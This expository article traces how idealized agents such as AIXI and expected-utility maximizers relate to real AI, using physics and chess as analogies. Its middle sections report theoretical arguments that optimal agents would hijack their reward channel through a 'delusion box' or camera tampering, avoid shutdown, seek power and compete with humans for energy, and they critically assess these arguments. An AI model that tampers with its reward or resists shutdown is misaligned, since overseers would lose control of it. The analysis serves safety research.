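# From ideal agents to realistic AI: removing the idealizations in AIXI and expected-utility theory one step at a time

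## The ideal agents and the idea of removing an idealization

In decision theory and AI theory, an ideal agent is a mathematical description of a decision-maker that always chooses as well as its information allows. Two such descriptions are common in arguments about the safety of advanced AI. One is the expected-utility agent, the standard picture of rational choice in economics and philosophy. The other is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, which extends this picture to a learning agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. Nobody can build AIXI, or an expected-utility agent for problems much bigger than a toy. Both descriptions assume unlimited computation, knowledge of every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, and perfect choice.

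Physicists often work out how things move without friction or air resistance, and then add them back. We can try the same with the ideal agents and ask which conclusions about them still hold, but we first have to state the ideals exactly.

### The expected-utility agent

An expected-utility agent attaches a number, the utility, to every possible outcome, and a probability to every outcome under each action it could take. For each action it multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds up the products:

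$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ runs over the outcomes, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of $s$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(s)$ is the utility of $s$. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

A delivery robot can take one of two routes. The bridge gets it there on time, which is worth 10, unless the bridge jams, which has probability 0.1 and is worth −20. The long road always gets it there a little late, which is worth 6. The bridge's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so an ideal agent takes the bridge. If the probability of a jam rises to 0.2, the bridge's expected utility falls to 4 and the agent takes the road. The switch comes at a probability of 2/15, or about 0.133. A real robot that had crossed the bridge a few dozen times could not tell 0.13 from 0.14, but the ideal agent would always take the bridge at 0.13 and the road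 at 0.14.

The definition leaves open where the probabilities come from, and AIXI is an answer to that question.

### AIXI, step by step

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models an agent interacting with its environment in a series of cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's utility is the sum of the rewards it will receive up to some last cycle $m$. Future rewards have to be included because, in a series of chess games where only a win is rewarded, an agent that considered only the current cycle's reward would play badly.

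The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one. Each hypothesis is a program $q$ for a fixed universal Turing machine (a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer). The program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI learns only by discarding programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen so far.

Many programs will always fit the history, so each program $q$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, which is 32 times the weight of a 15-bit program, 1/32,768. The weight is the chance of writing the program by accident with fair coin flips, one per bit. It also quantifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The weighted average of all these environments is the universal mixture. More generally, a universal mixture averages over every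 environment in some universal class, such as the computable ones, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

Ray Solomonoff, who devised the mixture for predicting sequences, proved a strong guarantee about its errors. Suppose a computable probability distribution generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the shortest program for that distribution is $K$ bits long. Then the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions sum to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$ plus a constant over the infinite sequence. If $K$ is 1,000, this bound is about 347 plus the constant. Since the total is finite, these errors must approach zero.

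To choose an action, the agent uses its predictions to plan ahead. Suppose only two programs are still consistent with the agent's observations, one 2 bits long and the other 3 bits long (unrealistically short, to keep the arithmetic easy). Under both programs, each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 4. The right lever gives nothing under the 2-bit program and 10 under the 3-bit program. The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

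If the agent has one pull, left is worth 4 and right is worth 10/3, or about 3.33, so it pulls left. If it has two pulls, it pulls right first. Pulling left first would teach it nothing, so the best it could do next is pull left again, for a total of 8. Pulling right first shows it which program is true. With probability 1/3 the lever gives 10 and the agent pulls it again, for a total of 20. With probability 2/3 the lever gives nothing and the agent switches to the left lever, for a total of 4. The average is about 9.33, which is more than 8.

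The calculation alternates between taking a maximum wherever the agent has a choice and an average wherever the environment responds. This produces exploration without a special rule for it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its reward and stops once it is sure enough of its environment.

Putting the pieces together gives the formula for AIXI, here in the action, observation and reward notation of *Intuitive explanation of AIXI*, a post on the Alignment Forum:

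$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The agent has already seen the percepts before cycle $k$, and the later ones belong to an imagined future, so this sum measures how plausible that future is given the past. Dividing by the total weight of the programs consistent with the past would make it a proper probability, but Hutter leaves the divisor out because it is the same for every action. The bracket $(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$ is the total reward in that future. Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each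 $\max$ picks the best action for that cycle. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

AIXI is the best agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Genewein and colleagues note that some other agent may well do better in any given environment. Hutter also acknowledges that the guarantee for prediction has no counterpart for action, and that no universal agent can learn to do as well as possible in every environment. For example, a predictor that gets a digit wrong still sees the next one, but an agent whose first action locks a door may never find out what was behind it.

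### Where the three distortions sit

The formula assumes unlimited computation in two places, the search over future actions and percepts and the sum over programs. The search's alternating maxima and sums form a tree that branches at every action and every percept. With 2 actions, 4 percepts and 20 cycles to go, the tree has $8^{20}$ endpoints, or about $10^{18}$. Hutter had much richer agents in mind, with messages about as long as video images, which gives roughly $2^{65536}$ combinations of action and percept in a single cycle. Searching such a tree is infeasible in practice, but the tree is finite, so a big enough computer could work out the best action if the agent knew the true environment and that environment were computable. No computer of any size can evaluate the full formula exactly, because the sum covers infinitely many programs, some of them run forever without printing the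 next percept, and no general procedure can tell which.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The formula makes this assumption in the condition under the last sum, $q(a_1\ldots a_m) = o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. A program's output follows logically from its text, and the formula treats that output as known, even when computing it would take longer than the age of the universe.

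The expected-utility agent has the same ability, but it is harder to spot because it is built into the probabilities. Suppose the robot knows that the bridge opens if and only if the ticket number is prime, and that its ticket reads 1,000,003. The laws of probability assign probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what the agent is certain of. The number is prime, so the ideal robot is certain at once that the bridge will open. A real robot first has to divide the number by the 168 primes below 1,000. While it is still dividing, it could sensibly believe that the number is probably prime, but the standard theory does not allow that.

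The third distortion, exact optimization, is the assumption that the agent always finds the best available action or policy. (A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history.) The assumption appears in the $\arg\max$ and in every $\max$ after it. The inner ones are easy to overlook, but they mean that the agent counts on its own later choices being perfect too. An agent that expects to choose badly later has less use for information now, and in the two-lever example this changes the better first pull from right to left. If the agent knew that it would make its second pull at random, pulling right first would be worth 7 and pulling left first 7.67.

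AIXI has unrealistic features that these three do not cover. For example, the agent and the environment are separate machines with private memories, so AIXI is never part of the world it reasons about.

### Galilean idealization

Scientists routinely build models on assumptions they know are false. *Infinite Idealizations in Science* (Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues) lists perfectly rational agents alongside point masses as ordinary examples. For the ideal agents, the purpose of the false assumption matters, and so does whether anyone intends to remove it.

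In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), the philosopher Ernan McMullin named one kind of idealization after Galileo. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, quotes his description of it as a "deliberate simplifying of something complicated" to gain at least a partial understanding. McMullin found that scientists may simplify the situation itself, as an experimenter does by shutting out every cause but one, or simplify the model and leave the world as it is. AIXI is clearly a simplified model.

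McMullin defended the practice by arguing that scientists can gradually put the complications back. One of his cases was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the nucleus never moves and the electron obeys Newton's mechanics. Electrons in low orbits move too fast for Newton's mechanics to be accurate. Luo and Chua (2026) describe in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* how Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity to the model. His version accounted for a fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's did not predict, and it reduced to Bohr's wherever the electron was slow compared with light. The old results had not depended on the false assumption that the electron obeys Newton's mechanics, which was a reason to trust them.

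De-idealization means replacing a distorting assumption with a more realistic one and working out what changes. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) takes idealization to be the intentional introduction of distortion into a theory. It defines a Galilean idealization as a distortion that makes a problem tractable and that scientists expect to remove later, as their methods and computers improve. A minimal model, by contrast, keeps only the few factors that produce the phenomenon, and scientists don't intend to correct it.

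Removing the distortion also tests the conclusions. Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Philosophers dispute how often anyone can remove idealizations completely, but a less idealized model is enough to show that some conclusions depend on them.

There are decent grounds for reading AIXI this way. Hutter calls incomputability the model's major drawback, and in the same work he constructs a version that a computer could in principle run. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the model "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", an unrealistic case that one must be able to picture before turning to harder ones.

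The comparison is imperfect because Bohr and Sommerfeld were describing the same hydrogen atom, while engineers did not arrive at today's AI systems by removing assumptions from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, say that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. We have to argue case by case whether a language model is a corrected AIXI or something different.

### A falling ball and four verdicts

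A falling ball shows what removing an idealization can do to a conclusion, and here, unlike with AIXI, everyone knows the correction. The example is the philosopher John Norton's, and Bakshi sets it out. In a vacuum, a body that starts from rest has the speed $v = gt$ after $t$ seconds, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. Air adds a drag that grows with speed. For a body of unit mass,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - \mu v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(t) = \frac{g}{\mu}\left(1 - e^{-\mu t}\right)$$

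where $\mu$ measures how strongly the air holds the body back. Let $\mu$ be 0.05 per second for a dense ball and 0.5 for a light one. Real drag on a ball in air grows more nearly with the square of the speed, which would change the numbers but not the pattern. The equations then give the following, with the later rows assuming a very long drop through air of constant density.

| | Vacuum | Dense ball in air | Light ball in air |
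|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fall 20 metres | 2.02 s | 2.05 s | 2.43 s |
| Speed after 1 second | 9.8 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| Speed after 1 minute | 588 m/s | 186 m/s | 19.6 m/s |
| Highest speed it can approach | none | 196 m/s | 19.6 m/s |

From the vacuum model alone, one might conclude that a dense ball takes about two seconds to fall 20 metres. Adding air to the model increases the time by less than 2 per cent. The conclusion is *preserved*, meaning that it is still accurate enough for its intended use after the correction.

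The vacuum model also implies that all bodies fall equally fast. In air, the light ball lands more than a third of a second after the dense one, but any two balls that are both dense enough still land almost together. The conclusion is *weakened*, which means that it holds only with an extra condition, over a smaller range, or less strongly than before.

In a vacuum, a falling body gets faster without limit. Air resistance *reverses* this conclusion, because the speed levels off at $g/\mu$, even though the same correction for the same ball barely changed the fall time. So it makes little sense to ask whether the vacuum is a good idealization in general, rather than for a particular conclusion.

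Even a small drag imposes a top speed. If $\mu$ is a thousand times smaller, the top speed is a thousand times higher. The vacuum formula is a good approximation only while $\mu t$ is much less than 1. For the dense ball, $\mu t$ reaches 1 after 20 seconds, and the claim that speed grows without limit is about times long after that. Conclusions about the long run, or about an extreme, are therefore the ones to recheck when an idealization is removed. Some of the best-known safety arguments about ideal agents are of this type.

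Finally, a conclusion may be *not expressible* in the more realistic model. Suppose the falling body is a bucketful of water tipped out of a balloon. The vacuum formula assigns the body one speed at every moment, but in air the water breaks up into drops of many sizes, and the big ones fall faster than the small ones. The claim "The body is falling at 98 metres per second after ten seconds" no longer applies, because there is no longer a single body. One could define the average speed of the drops, but a claim about that average would be a new claim and would need its own argument. Similarly, a claim about what an agent should do according to its utility function is not expressible if the machine that replaces the ideal agent has no utility function.

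## What is concluded about safety from the ideal agents

Researchers have drawn two main warnings from the ideal agents: a reward maximizer will take control of whatever delivers its reward, and an optimal agent will usually avoid shutdown. A result about AIXI's prior complicates both. Some of the premises behind these conclusions are idealizations, such as exact optimization. Others are design choices or facts about the agent's surroundings, and a more realistic account of computation does not change them.

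### The delusion box

AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, so anything that alters the percept can alter the reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the environment and the agent's inputs. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which can replace the incoming observation and reward with anything.

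If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that is certain the box exists will program it to show a reward of 1 forever, because no task can pay more. Now suppose the agent gives the box a probability $P$ of existing, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if the box exists but it does its ordinary work instead. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P \times 1$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Ordinary work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\times 1$, since the reward cannot exceed 1 in any case. The agent will therefore use the box once

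$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar r), \qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If ordinary work has an expected reward of 0.6, the agent switches to the box by the time it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. It may well switch earlier, because both estimates lean in favour of ordinary work.

This is a case of reward intervention, in which an agent takes control of the process that delivers its reward instead of doing the task its designers meant to encourage. Researchers often call it wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains.

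Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to agents with other aims. An agent that gets its utility from observing that it has reached a goal will use the box to produce that observation. An agent that gets its utility from predicting its inputs will use the box to make them predictable. But an agent that maximizes what it learns about the environment will not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. All these agents optimize perfectly, so exact optimization leads to reward intervention only if fake inputs can satisfy the agent's utility.

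An agent that did nothing but display a 1 to itself would be useless, though not obviously dangerous. In the second half of their paper, however, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The agent can now lose the program that keeps the box set to 1. In a simplified case where the only alternative program sets the reward to 0, they argue that the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. (AIXI has no code in the world to protect. It represents death as missing probability, a point that belongs with its computable version, AIXItl.)

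Ring and Orseau present all this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. They idealize their agents, which need not be computable and always choose the best action. In the part about survival, an infinitely fast device also runs the agents' code. The other premises, which have nothing to do with computing power, are that there is a box, that it can fake whatever the utility depends on, and that the agent has already explored enough to believe in it.

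In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard challenges the premise about utility by proposing to define utility on the agent's model of the world rather than on its inputs. If an agent values a clean room and its model represents the room as dirty, it gains nothing by covering its camera with a picture of a clean one. The proposal requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent without one, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has simpler problems than wireheading.

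### Testing where the reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would learn about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to justify this assumption by arguing that an advanced agent would find out through experiment. Cohen and Hutter retell the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward.

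The magic box removes the common worry that people might measure the wrong thing. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that simply telling the agent to make the world better won't work, because nobody has a clear way to turn that sentence into a program that selects actions accordingly. The argument below therefore assumes that the agent learns its goal from the reward signal alone.

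1. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward.
2. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. On the box hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the camera hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees.
3. Unless the agent starts with a strong conviction about such details, it will find both hypotheses plausible.
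4. The hypotheses disagree about what happens if something comes between the box and the camera. A rational agent will test this if the test risks little reward, for example by holding up a piece of paper with a different number on it.
5. The reward follows the paper. The agent discards the box hypothesis and from then on maximizes the number that the camera sees.

Step 4 works like the two-lever example, where AIXI gave up a safe reward to find out which program was true. Suppose the agent has 1,000 cycles left, its ordinary work earns 0.6 per cycle, and the test takes one cycle. If the box hypothesis is true, assume the agent earns nothing during the test and then returns to ordinary work. If the camera hypothesis is true, it earns 1 in that cycle and every later one. If the camera hypothesis has probability $p$, testing has an expected total reward of $1{,}000p + 999 \times 0.6 \times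 (1-p)$, compared with 600 for never testing. Testing is worthwhile once $p$ is above 0.0015, or about 1 in 670. With only ten cycles left, $p$ must exceed 0.13, and with one cycle left, 0.6.

The same numbers show how strong the conviction in step 3 would have to be. AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The agent still runs the test if the camera hypothesis takes 9 more bits to write down than the box hypothesis, which puts its odds at 1 to 512, but not if it takes 10 more. Doubling the number of cycles makes up for one more bit, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will run the test unless its prior is very heavily against the camera hypothesis.

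Concluding that this leads to catastrophe requires further premises. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. People need that energy too. If an agent can gain enough power to take it, and if advanced agents beat humans in direct competition, nothing is left for us to live on.

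No step of this argument is a theorem, and none involves a universal mixture or an infinitely fast computer. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne want it to apply to machines that someone might build. But it still idealizes the agent somewhat, because the agent has to think of the camera hypothesis and then give a possibility of 1 in 500 its proper weight. An agent that rounded such chances down to zero would keep doing its job and never find out about the camera.

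The long planning horizon matters at least as much. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that an agent hijacking its reward is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Like AIXI, their alternative, BoMAI, is far beyond any real computer and plans perfectly, but it plans only for the current episode. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator who types in its rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Its actions can affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it was trying to maximize, so gaining power there would not increase those rewards.

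Influence outside the room is of no use to the agent if its model of the world is right about where rewards come from. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the design, explains that the same ambiguity about the source of rewards arises inside the room. The operator gives a reward and the computer stores it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a model in which the agent receives what the operator gave fits the past as well as one in which it receives what the computer has stored. Under the second model, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting some process after leaving the room. BoMAI's safety therefore depends on an assumption about its world-models as well as on the locked door.

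### Optimal policies and shutdown

Reward intervention is a problem for agents that learn from a reward signal, but the argument about power is meant to apply more generally. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, because staying in operation and having resources help with almost any goal. Critics replied that this attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that for optimal policies the tendency can come from the structure of the environment, without human-like drives.

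Their setting is a Markov decision process. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future counts.

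In one example, an agent has two actions. "Off" leads to a shutdown state, which the agent never leaves. "On" leads to a corridor, where the agent chooses one of three rooms to enter and stay in permanently. We do not know the agent's rewards, so we draw one for each state, independently and from the same continuous distribution.

If the agent cares only about the long run, the corridor doesn't matter, and the agent goes to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are reached through "on", so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three cases out of four.

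A less far-sighted agent avoids it less often. Let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1. Per step, with suitable weighting, "on" is worth $(1-\gamma)$ times the corridor's reward plus $\gamma$ times the best room's. The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the best of three rooms averages 3/4. The chance that a uniform draw for the shutdown state falls below some value between 0 and 1 is just that value, so

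$$P(\text{on is optimal}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

For an agent that considers only the next reward, this is 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.725.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from that state onward, averaged over the possible reward functions. The definition excludes the reward of the state itself, which the agent can't control. With uniformly distributed rewards, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the corridor 3/4. Choosing "on" therefore counts as seeking power in their sense, even though the agent doesn't value power itself.

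The theorem also holds without random rewards. Four different numbers can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest number is assigned to a state reachable through "on". More generally, if the final outcomes reachable through one action include a copy of those reachable through another, plus others, then an agent that maximizes its average reward prefers the first action under most such rearrangements. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

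It is also where I would expect the most misreading of the theorem, if "most reward functions" becomes "most AI systems".

Developers do not choose rewards by shuffling numbers, and if they give shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the optimal policy always shuts down. The count also depends on the agent's options. If it had three ways of shutting down, each with its own reward, the long-run figure in the example would fall from three quarters to one half.

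The theorem assumes that the agent optimizes exactly and plans in a finite environment whose workings it knows completely. It also assumes that one action leaves more outcomes open than another, which is not an idealization and is often true of staying on compared with being shut down. Turner and colleagues leave the extension from optimal to learned policies to future work. Agents that choose imperfectly, or that are unsure of their own objective as in the off-switch game, need separate treatment. An agent's preference for three rooms over none also does not show that it would take power over people, which the theorem covers only if the environment has the right structure.

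### When the prior decides

AIXI's behavior can depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, because its weights depend on the lengths of programs, which vary between machines much as the length of a text varies between languages. AIXI's definition alone may therefore not settle what it does, even in principle. The choice matters little for prediction, because switching machines adds a constant to $K$ in Solomonoff's bound and the total error stays finite.

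The choice of universal machine can greatly affect how AIXI acts, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Their argument can be illustrated with a hypothetical environment that behaves like the real one as long as the agent stays where it is, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent moves. One can construct a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it starts with a probability of, say, 0.95. If staying put earns 0.1 per cycle, AIXI stays put, because the expected reward for moving is at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per cycle, even if every other hypothesis promises the maximum. As long as AIXI stays, the hypothetical environment predicts exactly the same percepts as the real one, so AIXI never observes evidence against it.

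Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold fixed in advance. AIXI is still optimal on average over environments, weighted by that prior, but this optimality is no longer a good guide to how well it performs.

Ring and Orseau describe a similar trap for their survival agent, using a technique that Orseau had earlier applied to AIXI. In their example, one action deletes the agent's program for a single step. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never tries that action again, so it would never learn if the action later became harmless.

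More computing power would not change what either agent does, since both already have as much as they could use. The claim that AIXI will seize control of its reward does not hold for every choice of universal machine, even before any idealization is removed. A prior that gives enough weight to the hypothesis that touching the camera makes the reward 0 forever can keep AIXI from running the test with the piece of paper, provided that its ordinary work yields enough reward.

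In AIXI's defence, not every missed opportunity is a failure of rationality. A person who thinks that a switch is 95 per cent likely to electrocute them is sensible to leave it alone, even though they will never find out if they were wrong. In a world with irreversible mistakes, an agent that insists on trying everything will eventually make one.

The problem with the agent that stays put is that its 95 per cent estimate comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of machine, whereas the person may have seen a warning sign. The punishing environment would probably be harder to write down in an ordinary programming language, but the theory has no agreed definition of a natural machine, so it cannot rule out the bad ones. One response is to take the risky choices away from the agent. BoMAI, for instance, explores only by asking a human mentor what to do. The guarantees for this approach belong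 with the discussion of learned predictors.

### Learning from machines that nobody can build

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard, 2014) defends drawing safety conclusions from ideal agents by comparing the practice with work in other fields. Eric Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of devices that physical law allows but nobody can make yet. In 1959 Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics would let someone write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area than that. Alan Turing worked out what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before others built them.

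Muehlhauser and Hibbard argue that testing and formal verification work only on particular AI systems that already exist, while a mathematical description of a whole class of agents can reveal a problem early enough to look for a solution. Besides the delusion box, they cite Daniel Dewey's conclusion that an AIXI-like agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Dewey went on to propose agents that learn what people value from evidence instead of maximizing a reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard hope mathematical models of agents will prompt this kind of research.

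They do not include AIXI itself, because it is uncomputable and exploratory engineering is about things that could exist. They rely on computable variants for environments that contain a finite amount of information, and they maintain that the safety results do not depend on infinite computation. This seems right for the delusion box, because the inequality $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$ does not involve computing power. It applies to any agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward and believes in the box firmly enough. Always picking that action is also an idealization, however, and a computable agent can still satisfy it.

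The evidence also varies in strength. The results on optimal policies and bad priors are theorems, but Turner and colleagues count reward functions in a small, fully known world. Leike and Hutter show how an agent would behave under some priors, not under a sensible one. The more alarming claims, that an advanced agent would seize its reward channel and then fight us for energy, rest on informal arguments.

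The comparison with physics also has a weakness. A physical limit applies to every device, so if no rocket can exceed a certain speed, a badly built rocket can't either. But an optimal agent only sets a limit on how much reward an agent can collect. A weaker agent will collect less, but this may be because it behaves completely differently, for example by reading the number on the magic box for years without ever considering the camera.

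## Chess: from the perfect player to working programs

Chess is the best-documented case of an impossible ideal that led to working machines. The perfect player was described in 1950. Programmers have since replaced its impossible parts, and anyone can test the replacements in actual games.

### Shannon's perfect player

Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), explained how a machine could play perfectly if time did not matter. The machine would list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every possible game ended. Every game must end because Shannon counts it as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would then work backwards from the final wins, draws and losses, giving each position the value of the best move for White if it is White's turn, or the worst move for White if it is Black's. Like AIXI, this procedure,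 called minimax, takes a maximum over the player's own moves, but it takes a minimum where AIXI takes an average, because it assumes the opponent always finds the best reply.

A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply make about 1,000 combinations, and 40 moves on each side make about $10^{120}$. At a million lines a second, choosing the first move would take around $10^{106}$ years. (Shannon wrote only that it would take more than $10^{90}$.)

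He therefore made two corrections. The machine stops after a fixed number of moves, and it scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Leaving out the king and some details about pawns, his example was

$$f = 9(Q-Q') + 5(R-R') + 3(B-B'+N-N') + (P-P') + 0.1(M-M')$$

The unprimed letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and legal moves, and the primed letters count Black's. Shannon illustrated the search with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that scores +1.

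An exact evaluation would need only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. To a perfect player, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Shannon imagined two such players looking at the pieces and settling the result without making a move. A fallible player needs finer distinctions because it can still lose from a winning position, and it has more room for error when a queen ahead than when a pawn ahead.

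### Faster search and learned evaluation

The next big improvement, alpha-beta pruning, shortened the search without making it less accurate. Suppose the program in Shannon's example has already found that White's first move guarantees +1. It then finds a reply to the second move worth −7. Black can hold White to −7 or less after that move, so the program can drop it without searching the other replies. As *Research Re* (2024) explains, searching the skipped positions could never change the value of the starting position. With 30 moves in every position, a search six single moves deep has 729 million endpoints. If the program happens to search the best moves first, alpha-beta needs only about 54,000 of them.

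In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match. Deep Blue used minimax search with a hand-designed evaluation function. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites faster hardware, which allowed deeper searches, as a key reason for its success.

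Later programs learned their evaluations. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network by playing against itself and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising lines instead of searching them all to the same depth. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives the rule that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses to decide where to look next. In each position, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

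$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the move's average result so far, $P_a$ is the network's initial rating of it, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant. The search tries moves that the network rates highly early on, but it keeps favoring them only if they produce good results.

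Stockfish, the other leading program, kept alpha-beta search but replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91 per cent. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2,747 and Stockfish 18 at 3,692, and predicts that the original would win none of 100 games against Stockfish 18.

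Some recent networks play strongly without any search during the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one to predict Stockfish's estimates for 15.3 billion pairs of positions and moves. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the highest. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them at classical time controls. The network of Ruoss and colleagues still depends on search, because Stockfish used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce its training data.

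The network also had a weakness that recalls Shannon's two perfect players. Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced mate the same value, 100 per cent, so the values did not favour a quick mate over a slow one. The network sometimes switched between winning plans and risked a draw or even a loss, until they let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. All winning moves are equally good for a perfect player, but not for one that may make a mistake later.

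### Solving the unlimited version first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, draw a general lesson from this history. They recommend unbounded analysis, which means working out how to solve a problem if computing power were unlimited before looking for a practical solution.

Their cautionary example is Edgar Allan Poe. In an 1836 essay, he correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position.

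Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that Poe was missing the idea of backtracking search. A machine that can work through a tree of possible moves and backtrack does not need a single necessary move. Without that idea, they argue, one could hardly justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, written as a dialogue, makes the stronger claim that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with infinite computing power are confused about the problem itself, which is a more basic difficulty than inefficiency.

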